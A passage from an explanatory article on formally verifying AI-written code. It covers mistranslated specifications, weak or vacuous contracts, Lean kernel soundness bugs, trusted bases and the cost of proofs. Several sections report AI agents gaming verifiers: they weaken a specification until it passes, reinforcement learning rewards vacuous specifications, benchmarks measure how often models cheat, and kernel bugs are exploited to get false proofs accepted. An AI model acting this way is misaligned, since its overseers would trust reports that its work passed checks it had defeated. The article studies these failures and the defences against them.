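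One of the original steps was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 45", which is correct because 3^(x+2) = 9 × 3^x. The altered version had 51 in place of 45. Kimina, a language model trained for such translations, translated the altered step into a statement about natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement is vacuously true and Lean accepts a proof of it. In translating the original step, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

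Cornish and colleagues call this "silent correction". All four of the specially trained systems did it often, and those that were better at translating correct steps did it more. The researchers suspect that training on provable statements causes it. General-purpose language models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it much less. The same error can occur with students' work. A student might forget to transpose a matrix, for example, and the translation would put the transpose back. Experts found that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, translated 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones.

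*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent based on GPT-5.2 that translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning by two language models. (Tolmach and Klaus had earlier quoted 89.5% and 60.5% from the same study.) People reviewed all 67 translations that the models had rejected and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so most of the gap between the two rates reflects real translation errors.

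Lean's error messages helped the agent produce well-formed statements, but they contain no information about the intended meaning. Across different sets of tools, adding the messages raised the share of well-formed translations by 49.3 percentage points, and nearly half of that gain came from statements the judges rejected.

Newer language models do much better on this test. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of about 95% of the statements without any tools, and the judge accepted 83%. An AI-assisted review attributed only 4 of their 54 rejections to translation errors, and most of the rest to mistakes by the older judge. The review did not cover the accepted translations, and both language models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, error rates from older language models probably overstate how often the best current ones mistranslate a clear statement,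 though requests for software are rarely as precise as textbook theorems.

### Why an agent may weaken the statement

When a check fails, an agent can make it pass by repairing the code, improving the proof or weakening the statement. In the first version of the leased job, for example, TLC finds a run in which done reaches 2. The right repair lets only the current owner commit. Changing one character of the invariant, from done ≤ 1 to done ≤ 2, also makes the check pass because two workers can commit at most twice, but it leaves the bug that charges the customer twice.

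An agent may fail to find a repair or a proof, but it can always weaken a statement until it becomes provable. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely, and if the reward depends only on whether the verifier accepts the result, a weaker statement earns the same reward as a correct repair. The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone. Even without this training, an agent that keeps trying edits until a check passes will sometimes stop at a weaker statement because it finds one before it finds a correct repair.

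*SpecRL* (2026) describes this problem in training a language model to write specifications. A vacuous specification that verifies can score higher than a serious attempt that doesn't, so the model may learn to write vacuous ones. The training procedure therefore gives no reward for specifications that contain "ensures true" or "requires false".

Tests of agents on other tasks suggest that the tendency to cheat varies greatly between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which an agent could pass a check without doing the task. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that models often learn this behavior from training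 that rewards them for passing checks.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. The next lowest rate on CheatBench was 39%. These results cover agents' tasks in general, so they don't show how often agents weaken specifications, but they suggest that a team shouldn't rely on its choice of language model to prevent that.

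### Can the assumptions be satisfied?

The easiest safeguard is to use a solver to check whether any input satisfies the precondition. If the solver returns "unsat", the proof is vacuous. This check would catch both the contract for lists of negative length and the translation that required 3^x = 5 for a natural number x. A similar query can show whether a postcondition is true of every possible output.

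*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) ran both queries on 7,081 programs that had specifications written by language models and proofs accepted by Verus. The queries flagged only 104, while tests with concrete inputs and outputs found faults in 1,672. The totals are out of date because the study used models, such as GPT-4o, that are well behind current ones, but the comparison shows how much the queries miss.

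These checks pass any contract that requires anything at all. "The result is at least 0" passes because it rules out negative numbers. A contract that accepts only lists of exactly one number also passes, because such lists exist. Verifying a caller that supplies a longer list would expose the problem, since the call violates the precondition, but the problem would stay hidden if the caller were not verified.

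### Running the specification on right and wrong outputs

A better test is to evaluate the postcondition on particular results. For the list [5, 3, 7], it should accept 7 and reject 0. The postcondition "result >= 0" accepts both, so it is too weak. For [−5, −2], it rejects the correct answer, −2, so it is also too strong.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Post2Exe, a tool that tests Verus postconditions. It translates a postcondition into an ordinary Rust program and runs it on wrong outputs, all of which it should reject. The wrong outputs come from running faulty variants of correct programs and from altering correct answers directly. A typical problem has about 2,600 of them.

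One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, or [−1, −1] if the number is absent. Its postcondition accepted [−9, −8] because it didn't require each position to be −1 or non-negative. Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions among about a thousand problems. It could translate only 85% of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest.

Specifications need to be tested against wrong outputs as well as correct ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex would have passed on 77% of the problems if the tests had contained only valid inputs and correct outputs. Adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs lowered this to 58%.

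A verifier can also check ordinary tests without running them. Suppose a test calls Max on [5, 3, 7] and asserts that the result is 7. Dafny uses only the contract when it checks a caller, so the test fails if the contract is too weak, even if the code is correct. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that such tests exposed wrong postconditions in programs that the verifier had accepted. The tests missed faults in 4 of 110 programs, whose contracts allowed invalid inputs or restricted the output too much. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired all four after tests that were supposed to fail were added.

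A specification that passes every test can still differ from the intended one. Wang and colleagues used about fifteen test cases per task and proved 63.2% of the passing specifications equivalent to a reference specification. Some of the rest may also be equivalent, since a failed proof isn't evidence of a difference.

To measure the tests directly, Wang and colleagues made 943 known changes to correct specifications. The tests detected 81.8% of them. In one case, they missed the deletion of the condition N > 0 because every invalid input in the tests also violated another condition.

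The tests detected none of the 72 changes that made a postcondition stricter. Suppose a function should return the position of the largest number, or any of the tied positions if there is a tie. A specification that requires the first one is too strict, but it passes every test if the expected outputs come from a program that always returns the first one. This fault would make a gate block a correct program that returned the last tied position, but it wouldn't let wrong code through.

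All of these tests require known right answers, which a new application usually lacks. Some specifications are hard to run even with test suites. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) restated the specifications of 1,007 VeriContest problems for another tool and could check only 658 of them with tests. For most of the rest, a condition covered too many values to try or the tests took too long. Agents reviewed about half of the remaining specifications individually and samples of most of the others, and found none that were wrong.

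### Planting bugs in the code

An engineer can also plant a bug in a verified program and run the verifier again, as Antithesis' agent did in rqlite to check whether its tests would catch the bugs. If Dafny still accepts Max when it returns the smallest number, the contract is too weak.

A rejection is weaker evidence about the contract, because verifiers also check proof hints. Suppose the contract requires only that the result be in the list, but the loop invariant requires it to be at least as large as every number checked so far. When an engineer plants the bug, Dafny rejects the program because the invariant fails. The engineer might conclude that the contract rules out the bug, although it doesn't. Post2Exe avoids this mistake by running the postcondition on the faulty program's outputs, without a proof.

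Planting bugs also can't reveal a mistake that the code and the specification share. If the request was for the largest number, but the code returns the smallest and the specification requires the smallest, Dafny will correctly reject every planted bug that changes the result.

### Restricting what the agent can change

Some ways of cheating affect the proof rather than the statement. In Verus, "assume" and "admit" introduce facts without proof, and "external_body" makes the verifier accept a function's contract without checking its body. Xie and colleagues ran Verus with an option that forbids these constructs. Serbanuta and colleagues used Lean to list the axioms each proof depended on and allowed only Lean's three standard axioms.

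This closes an important loophole, but it doesn't detect weak statements. A proof that 0 ≥ 0 passes the check because it needs no unproved assumption. A theorem with the impossible condition 3^x = 5 also passes, because the condition is part of the theorem's statement and not an axiom.

Locking the specification prevents the agent from weakening it during the proof. Serbanuta and colleagues required the theorem and the generated code around it to stay byte-for-byte identical to the original. Locking the definitions as well stops the agent from redefining "MaxCorrect" to be always true. An agent that believed a theorem was false could give up and explain why instead of cheating. Under these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems, so locking need not prevent agents from finishing the work.

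Locking a specification also preserves its mistakes. In Tan's training experiment, one specification required only that the result be at least 0. The language model satisfied it without solving the intended problem or needing to edit anything. A locked specification can also be too strict, so a team needs a way for people to approve corrections.

Another precaution is to have one agent write the code and another write the specification without seeing the code, so that it can't copy a bug from the code into the specification. But two agents can misread a request in the same way, especially if they use the same language model. If both assume that "remove duplicates" means keeping one copy of each number, the proof will succeed even if the person wanted every repeated number removed. The pipeline built by Vempaty and colleagues had separate agents for specifications, code and proofs, all using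 Claude Opus 4.7, and its verified programs still failed 11% to 15% of the time.

Using language models from different companies helps only a little. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had approved. They caution that this agreement isn't independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Human review

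These checks can compare a specification with what the requester wanted only through examples or a reference that somebody supplied. People can make that comparison themselves, and they need to read only the specification and its definitions, not the proof. In VeriContest, the longest specification has 220 lines and the longest proof has 1,769.

Reviewers still miss errors in specifications. Experts had reviewed VeriContest's specifications before Post2Exe found the 60 incomplete postconditions. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of the 762 reference specifications in their study as suspicious, and a review found likely defects in 36 of them. After they repaired one by restoring a missing guarantee, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the repaired version.

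People also disagree about what a formal statement means. In one of the audits by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations. In another, most reviewers approved a translation that omitted the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

An engineer can make a specification easier to review by asking the solver for two different outputs that satisfy the postcondition for the same input. For "result >= 0" and the list [5, 3, 7], it might return 0 and 12, and a reviewer can see that both are wrong without knowing formal logic. For the function that removes every repeated number, it might return [1, 3, 4] and [4, 3, 1], and the reviewer has to decide whether the order matters. This method finds only postconditions that allow too much. To find one that is too strict, the reviewer has to think of a correct output and check whether the specification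 accepts it.

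## What can still fail when the proof is correct?

Even if a specification matches the request and the proof is valid, the program can crash, lose data or leak a secret. The proof relies on a trusted base, which for a compiled program includes the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime library, the operating system and the hardware. Most verified programs also contain some unverified code, for example to read files or communicate over a network.

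### Faults found around lean-zip

lean-zip is a version of the widely used compression library zlib, written in the language of the proof assistant Lean. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay from Lean's developers, reports that Claude produced it with minimal human guidance. The code passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved several theorems about it. The main one covers every compression level and every input smaller than 2^30 bytes, or about 1 GB:

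decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit isn't part of the zlib format. Claude needed some bound to complete the proof and chose this one.

The theorem covers only data that lean-zip compressed, but people also open files from strangers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an April 2026 test with hostile files. According to the post, ten agents had built and verified lean-zip. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to another Claude agent, in case it gave up when it learned the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers with tools that detect memory errors, completing 105.8 million executions in about 19 hours.

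Fuzzing found no memory errors in the code that Lean compiled from lean-zip. The round-trip theorem alone doesn't explain this, because it covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produces, and fuzzers mostly produce files that no compressor would write. Lean itself prevents many such errors, because an ordinary array access needs either a proof that the index is in bounds or a check at runtime.

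The agent found two faults, both outside the proved code. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads ZIP files and has no theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and the parser requested that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ library that every compiled Lean program uses. It occurs when the file claims a size of 2^64 − 1 bytes:

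1. The parser asks the runtime to read 2^64 − 1 bytes.
2. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own bookkeeping. The sum is too large for a 64-bit integer and wraps around to 23.
3. The runtime reserves 23 bytes of memory.
4. It then copies data from the file into this space with a limit of 2^64 − 1 bytes, so the data can overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

This is the same kind of mistake as the overflow in Java's binary search. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. lean-zip could have avoided both crashes by checking the claimed size against the file, as the standard unzip program does. The runtime fault would still have left vulnerable any other Lean program that took the number of bytes to read from an untrusted file.

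### From the proof to the running program

Rute (2023), in *Lean's TCB for executable programs*, passed on a question about what people have to trust when they run a compiled Lean program. Mario Carneiro, who develops an independent checker for Lean, answered with a list that includes the following:

| Part of the trusted base | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Logic and checker | The logic is consistent, and the checker applies it correctly |
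| Replaced functions | Fast versions written by hand behave like the definitions in the proof |
| Lean's compiler | The C code it produces behaves like the Lean program |
| The C compiler | The machine code behaves like the C code |
| Operating system and hardware | They run the program as documented |

Carneiro thought even unlimited effort could remove only the three middle rows from the trusted base. Anthropic's proofs about compiled RISC-V programs remove the compilers, but they still assume the processor works as described. Hardware can break that assumption. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program repeatedly reads memory to change bits in nearby memory it has no access to.

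Replaced functions are a particular risk because the proof and the running program use different code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a string. Given a request for one byte at an extremely high position, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but its compiled code returned the entire string. A program could therefore be proved to return an empty string and still return the whole text to its user.

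Lean can also run compiled code as part of a proof, which is faster than evaluating the definition step by step. Trail of Bits used this feature to prove that the same result was both empty and not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the company could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's list of axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch between the compiled code and the definition within five days.

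### Sixteen bugs in verified systems, 2017

Engineers found the same pattern long before agents could write proofs. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes, all of which had machine-checked proofs. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, keep copies of a service consistent across several machines. The third, Chapar, does this for stored data under a weaker guarantee.

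| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the system to the network, disk and runtime | 11 | Verdi removed the old copy of its data before the new one was safely on disk |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet could execute a request twice and still pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool approved any program if the solver crashed |
| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

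The connecting code was only a few hundred lines per system, but the proofs relied on false assumptions about it. Verdi assumed that one read from the network would return a complete request, although the operating system may deliver it in pieces. It also assumed that a crash could not leave a log entry half written. Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network but sent its messages over UDP, which can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data.

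One crash occurred in code generated from a proved function. When a Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another server called this function to list the missing requests. The function called itself once per request until it ran out of stack memory. The proof covered the function's output but not its memory use.

Finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is strong evidence for the proofs, since protocols are notoriously hard to implement. One year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users.

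IronFleet's build tool missed solver crashes because it read only the first message in the verifier's output. That message showed no errors, and the crash appeared in the next one. On an installation with mismatched libraries, the solver crashed every time, so even a program that asserted "false" passed. Fonseca and colleagues recommend regularly running the verifier on programs that it should reject. A deployment gate can do this in seconds, and should stop all deployments if one of those programs passes.

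They also built a toolkit that mainly tests the connecting code by simulating duplicated messages, incomplete disk writes and operating system errors. It detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Testing only this code takes much less effort than testing the whole system, because the proofs already cover the rest.

### Small kernels and the Collatz "disproof"

Proof tools can also contain errors that let them accept false statements. Dafny and Verus normally trust the SMT solver, a large and complicated program. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports that a misplaced overflow check in the solver cvc5 could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

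Lean reduces this risk by separating the search for a proof from the check. Any program, including a language model, can search for the proof, but it must produce a complete proof in a simple formal language. A small program called the kernel checks every step. A bug in the search program might prevent it from finding a proof or cause it to produce one that the kernel rejects, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. People therefore need to examine only the kernel's few thousand lines of code, however long the proof is. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 has about 17 million lines, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

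The proof checker's kernel can still have a bug. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a bug in its kernel.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces the bug to how the kernel checked some data type definitions. Lean's users can define new data types from existing ones, and for some nested definitions the kernel builds a simplified helper type. If a definition had a parameter that its data never used, the parameter disappeared from the helper type and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression given for that parameter could lead to a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. With such a proof, an agent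 could have proved that the first version of the leased job never commits twice.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), a public record of the vulnerability, notes that the proof of False used no axioms. Checking the list of axioms, which exposed the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, would not have exposed this one. Lean's developers released a fix on July 28, the day they received the report. Their release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), confirms that the bug allowed a proof of any theorem.

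The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda checked the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped, but it wrongly accepted the invalid expression because of an unrelated bug in how it checked the parts of a data structure. nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

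A second kernel helps because a false proof has to get past both. It protects best against accidental errors, since two separately written programs are unlikely to wrongly accept the same proof. Someone deliberately looking for a false proof can combine a different bug from each kernel, as in the disproof. A second kernel also helps less if it shares code or design with the first. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

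The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with Comparator, a tool that takes the theorem from a trusted file and the proof from an untrusted one. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, confirms that the theorem and its definitions haven't changed, checks the axioms, and passes the proof to the kernel. Lean now comes with five kernels, two of which have correctness proofs, and Comparator can require several of them to agree. Lean's *Comparator* explains that when two kernels must agree, users only have to assume that at least one of them is correct, which is a weaker assumption than that Lean's kernel is correct.

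More bugs turned up that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel. Two of them fixed bugs that could let a false proof pass Comparator if it used only Lean's own kernel. Language models are now good at finding such bugs, which helps the developers but could also help an agent rewarded for passing the check.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between two practitioners, Max and Thomas. Max bets that within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from Lean experts. He argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean. Thomas also expects AI to exploit more bugs, but thinks experts would notice. Comparator exports each proof as a plain data file, which experts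 can inspect without running the agent's code, and a trick that fools the kernel often causes visible errors elsewhere. For example, if someone writes the invalid Collatz definition as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

### Speed, memory and timing leaks

A verified program can be slow, like the AxDafny contest solutions that ran out of time. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean decoder for the Zstandard compression format. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove that its decoding tables have the right size and structure, but the decoder is ten times slower than the standard zstd program.

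Small edits can make a verified Lean program far slower without affecting any proof about its results. Lean changes an array in place if the program holds only one reference to it, and otherwise copies the whole array first. If a loop updates each entry of a million-entry array, an edit that keeps a second reference to the current array at every update might make the loop copy 10^12 entries instead of changing 10^6. The results are the same, so only a benchmark or an explicit limit on running time would reveal the problem.

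Running time can also leak secrets. Suppose a function compares a 16-byte password with a guess, one byte at a time, and stops at the first difference. It correctly returns true only when the two are equal. But a guess whose first byte is right takes slightly longer to reject than one whose first byte is wrong. An attacker who can measure the difference can find one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas trying every password could take 256^16.

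To rule out leaking a secret through branches or memory accesses, the specification has to compare two runs. If the runs differ only in the secret, they must take the same branches and access the same memory addresses. Invariants can't express this because they constrain each run separately. The proof also has to cover the machine code, because a compiler can turn code without branches into machine code that branches on the secret.

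### A disk that loses data

Proofs about stored data generally assume that the disk keeps whatever it has confirmed as saved. Some disks confirm a write while the data is still in temporary memory, and lose it if the power fails. In the repaired version of the leased job, this could happen:

1. A acquires the lease.
2. A commits the job and charges the customer. The disk confirms that done = 1.
3. The power fails, and the queue restarts with the older record, done = 0.
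4. B acquires the lease.
5. B commits the job and charges the customer again.

The invariant done ≤ 1 holds the whole time, because the power failure also erased the count. To expose the problem, the model therefore needs both a step that resets done to 0 and a separate count of charges that the failure cannot reset. A model checker would then find this run and report that the number of charges can reach 2.

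Engineers can keep the record on several machines, or give each job a number that the payment company uses to reject a second charge. Either change replaces the assumption about one disk with another, for example that the machines won't all lose the record at once.

### Language models inside a verified program

Some programs call a language model while they run, for example to read a complaint and propose a refund. Nobody can write a postcondition that defines the right refund for every complaint, and no practical method can prove how a large neural network will respond to every text it might receive. Turning off the model's randomness would make its answers repeatable, but people still couldn't predict its answers to new complaints.

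A proof can avoid this problem by assuming only that the language model returns a value, which could be anything. Let p be the price of an order and s the total refunded so far, with 0 ≤ s ≤ p. The language model proposes a refund r. The program pays it only if 0 ≤ r ≤ p − s, and otherwise sends the case to a person. After a payment, the total is s + r, which is at least 0 and at most s + (p − s) = p. So total refunds cannot exceed the price, even if a customer's message manipulates the language model. If a programmer forgot the check, a solver could return r = p + 1 as a counterexample.

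The proof doesn't establish that any refund is deserved. The language model could propose a full refund for every complaint, and the program would pay each one within the limit. Evidence about the quality of the model's answers can come only from measuring them or having people review them.

*Specifying a multimodal AI orchestrator in TLA+ before implementation* applies this approach to a service that combines language models, image and video generators, and search. Its developers worried about errors such as charging a user for a video that never arrives. In their TLA+ model, each AI service can return any outcome from a fixed set, such as success or a timeout. The model checker searched about 58,000 states of the server's logic and 30,000 of the user interface, and found several serious design errors before the developers wrote the code. They report no logic failures in the first three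 months of use.

The formal model has to include every possible outcome. If it includes only success and a timeout, the check doesn't cover a reply in the wrong format. A correctly formatted reply can still contain false information, so "success" in the model should not mean that the answer is correct.

Liveness needs particular care because a component that can return anything can return an unusable answer every time. A program that keeps asking until it gets a valid refund might never finish. The developers could assume that a valid answer eventually arrives, but nothing guarantees it. If the program instead passes the case to a person after a set number of attempts, the developers can prove that it stops asking by assuming only that each call returns or times out.

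## Is this worth its cost beside code review and testing?

For decades, formal verification was usually not worth the effort compared with code review and testing. The best-known figures come from seL4, a small verified kernel. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and according to Kleppmann, proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for every line of code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions an estimate that the same people could do it again in 8 person-years, or still about a fifth of a working day per line.

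Verification effort appears to grow faster than program size. The same essay combines the findings that proof length grows with the square of specification length and that specifications grow in proportion to the code. Doubling the code would then quadruple the effort, and scaling up from seL4's original effort, 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a single project.

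Kleppmann argues that few companies prove their code correct because bugs in most systems cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Suppose the queue for the leased job handles a million jobs a month, one job in 100,000 charges a customer twice, and each mistake costs $50 to put right. The bug then costs $500 a month. A specialist who needs four weeks for the proof, at $4,000 a week, costs $16,000, which the company takes 32 months to recover. If an agent can do it for $500, the proof pays for itself in one month. Even so, this calculation overstates the proof's value, which is only what it adds to cheaper checks. A model checker finds the same bug almost instantly once someone has written the model.

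In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that agents would cause this change in price. He argued that invented proof steps would do no harm, because the proof checker would reject them and the agent would try again. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture has since shown that checkers need some care too. Kleppmann expected the hard part to become writing the specification, which he considers far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

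Recent projects support the prediction about price, but they also show that verification still takes people's time. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on a manual proof that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. It now thinks agents could do more than 95% of that work, which would leave about one day for a person. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verifying the mathematics of a cryptographic system with Claude took one to two times as long as writing the paper about it, and exposed a real bug. The team found most of the other issues only after building its own tool to audit the result.

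Companies may also have little incentive to pay for proofs, even cheap ones. Kleppmann points out that users bear much of the cost of bugs, rather than developers. If customers never notice the second charge, the company has no financial reason to spend even $500 on a proof.

### Requirements that nobody has written down

Sceptics reply that most software has no stable specification to prove anything against. In evakhoury's (2025) Hacker News thread about Kleppmann's post, the commenter QuadrupleA listed everyday problems that verification hardly helps with, including confusing user interfaces, outside services that change, and customers who aren't clear about what they want. Engineers can model an outside service that fails or changes its responses, but they can't use a proof to decide what an undecided customer wants.

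Old systems have the opposite problem, since their behavior is settled but nobody has recorded it. ITmedia's *「仕様書がない」のにテストをどう作る？* (2026), a Japanese article on replacing such systems, describes design documents last updated 15 years ago. If an agent derives tests from the code instead, it treats existing bugs as correct behavior. Teams therefore often run past transactions through the old and new systems and compare the outputs. Altering the data can weaken this comparison. One team replaced every customer's name with "Test Taro" for privacy, which removed the long names that had overflowed a field on a printed form. Real transactions also rarely reach unusual branches, such as one that runs only on February 29.

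Writing precise requirements takes work even when the idea is simple. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives an example from an internal Amazon project that totals, for each library, the memory used by groups of servers that depend on it. When a library is out of date, its usage also counts toward its replacements. Suppose B and C replace library A, and D replaces both B and C. If servers that depend on A use 10 terabytes of memory, they should add 10 terabytes to D's total, not 20, even though two routes lead from A to D. A formal statement has to describe routes of any length and rule out double counting. Matsakis doubts that programmers will write such formulas by hand, but would trust an agent to write this one because the task is tedious rather than difficult.

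A requirement such as "display the warning prominently" has no obvious formula. For such requirements, Matsakis has the agent write an evidence file, which lists the code and tests it considered and explains why they satisfy the requirement. A gate checks that the file exists and that its inputs haven't changed. It can't check the explanation, so an agent could still justify wrong code convincingly. But the file gives a later reviewer specific claims to dispute, and it works for requirements that no solver could handle. Matsakis also warns against too much rigor early in a project, when developers still expect to change the details, but concedes that rigor can expose problems sooner.

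### Twenty-one logic bugs

Stating a rule can help even if nobody proves that the code follows it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs in which software breaks its own rules, which are often unwritten. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for. Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find them and concluded that the simplest worked best.

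Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the test, which used 21 known bugs, nine in the database SQLite, eight in an image library and four in compression software. Claude Mythos 5 received the unrepaired code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if an input made the unrepaired and repaired versions behave differently. The researchers ran each method three times per bug, both with and without telling Claude which rule the code violated.

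| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from Claude | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by Claude | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and solves for the inputs that lead to each branch. Claude spotted the 13 bugs in that row while reading the code, so they are little evidence that the tool is useful.

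Fuzzing did badly because a fuzzer needs a way to recognize wrong answers. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes a text-search library that returned "b" when the correct match was "zabb". Nothing crashed, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would have missed the bug. matklad recommends comparing the program with a simpler version known to be correct. A small fuzzer that matklad wrote to do this found that bug and another, although matklad knew in advance what to look for. The zeros in Anthropic's table are therefore poor evidence against fuzzing in projects that have a simpler version to compare against.

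Supplying the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs that review found and raised the number found by informal proofs from 8 to all 21. This is a strong argument for writing invariants down, whichever check a team uses afterward. The results probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers already knew the bugs and could supply exactly the rule that each one broke. A team writing invariants for new code has to guess which ones will matter.

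Memory may also have raised the scores. When asked about the bugs without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that developers had disclosed by 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognized by any model. The newer Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewing without the rule, found five of those nine and ten of the other twelve.

The "informal correctness proofs" were arguments in ordinary language that no proof checker examined. Without the rule, this method missed 13 of 21 real bugs, so an informal proof that finds no bugs is weak evidence that there are none. A machine-checked proof of the violated rule could not have succeeded while the bug was there, unless the proof tool itself was faulty. But informal proofs are good at finding bugs. They exposed more than 100 in the part of Linux that decides whether small programs may safely run inside the kernel, and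 several dozen type-safety problems in the Rust compiler. In one, the compiler accepted supposedly safe code that read memory the program had already released.

Agent review is also easy to buy. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*, Anthropic's service cost $15 to $25 per pull request in March 2026 and took about 20 minutes. Within Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. These figures come from the seller and measure false alarms, not missed bugs. Datadog's engineers say that automatic checks have replaced review as their main source of correctness, but they offer no comparison to support the claim.

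Someone then has to fix the bugs that the checks find. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026) describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month against widely used software. Each bug was easy to confirm, but the fixes could run to hundreds of lines and were harder to check than the bugs. Keles doubts that maintainers should spend time on a ten-year-old bug that no user has ever hit, and concludes that testing is most valuable while developers are still writing the code. That favors checking code before deployment over searching for bugs years later, except where an attacker might also look for them.

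### Repairing old proofs

Proofs also need upkeep. Every new feature may need a new proof and may break old ones, and proofs can fail even when the code hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes memory operations that Ochem had verified seven years earlier in SPARK, a version of Ada with contracts and a prover. The code was still correct, but the latest prover searched for proofs differently and no longer accepted some of the old ones. Ochem knew how to repair them, expected the work to take several days, and kept postponing it.

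An agent did the work in about an hour with a few general hints. It then simplified the proofs so the prover's time limit could drop from 600 seconds to 120. The agent spent most of the hour running the prover, which costs much less than running a language model.

Ochem's employer, AdaCore, sells SPARK. This was also a favorable case, because the specification hadn't changed, the code was already known to be correct, and comments for the prover explained why. The agent only had to find a new proof of the same property. If a company starts letting customers pay in two installments, "no job is charged twice" is no longer the right rule, and a person has to decide what replaces it before any agent can repair the proof. Frequent changes like this can keep verification expensive even if the proofs cost nothing.

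Verified code may also go unused. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified library for encrypted connections that took ten years to develop. Few applications adopted it, partly because its functions differed from those of the popular OpenSSL, so developers would have had to rewrite their programs.

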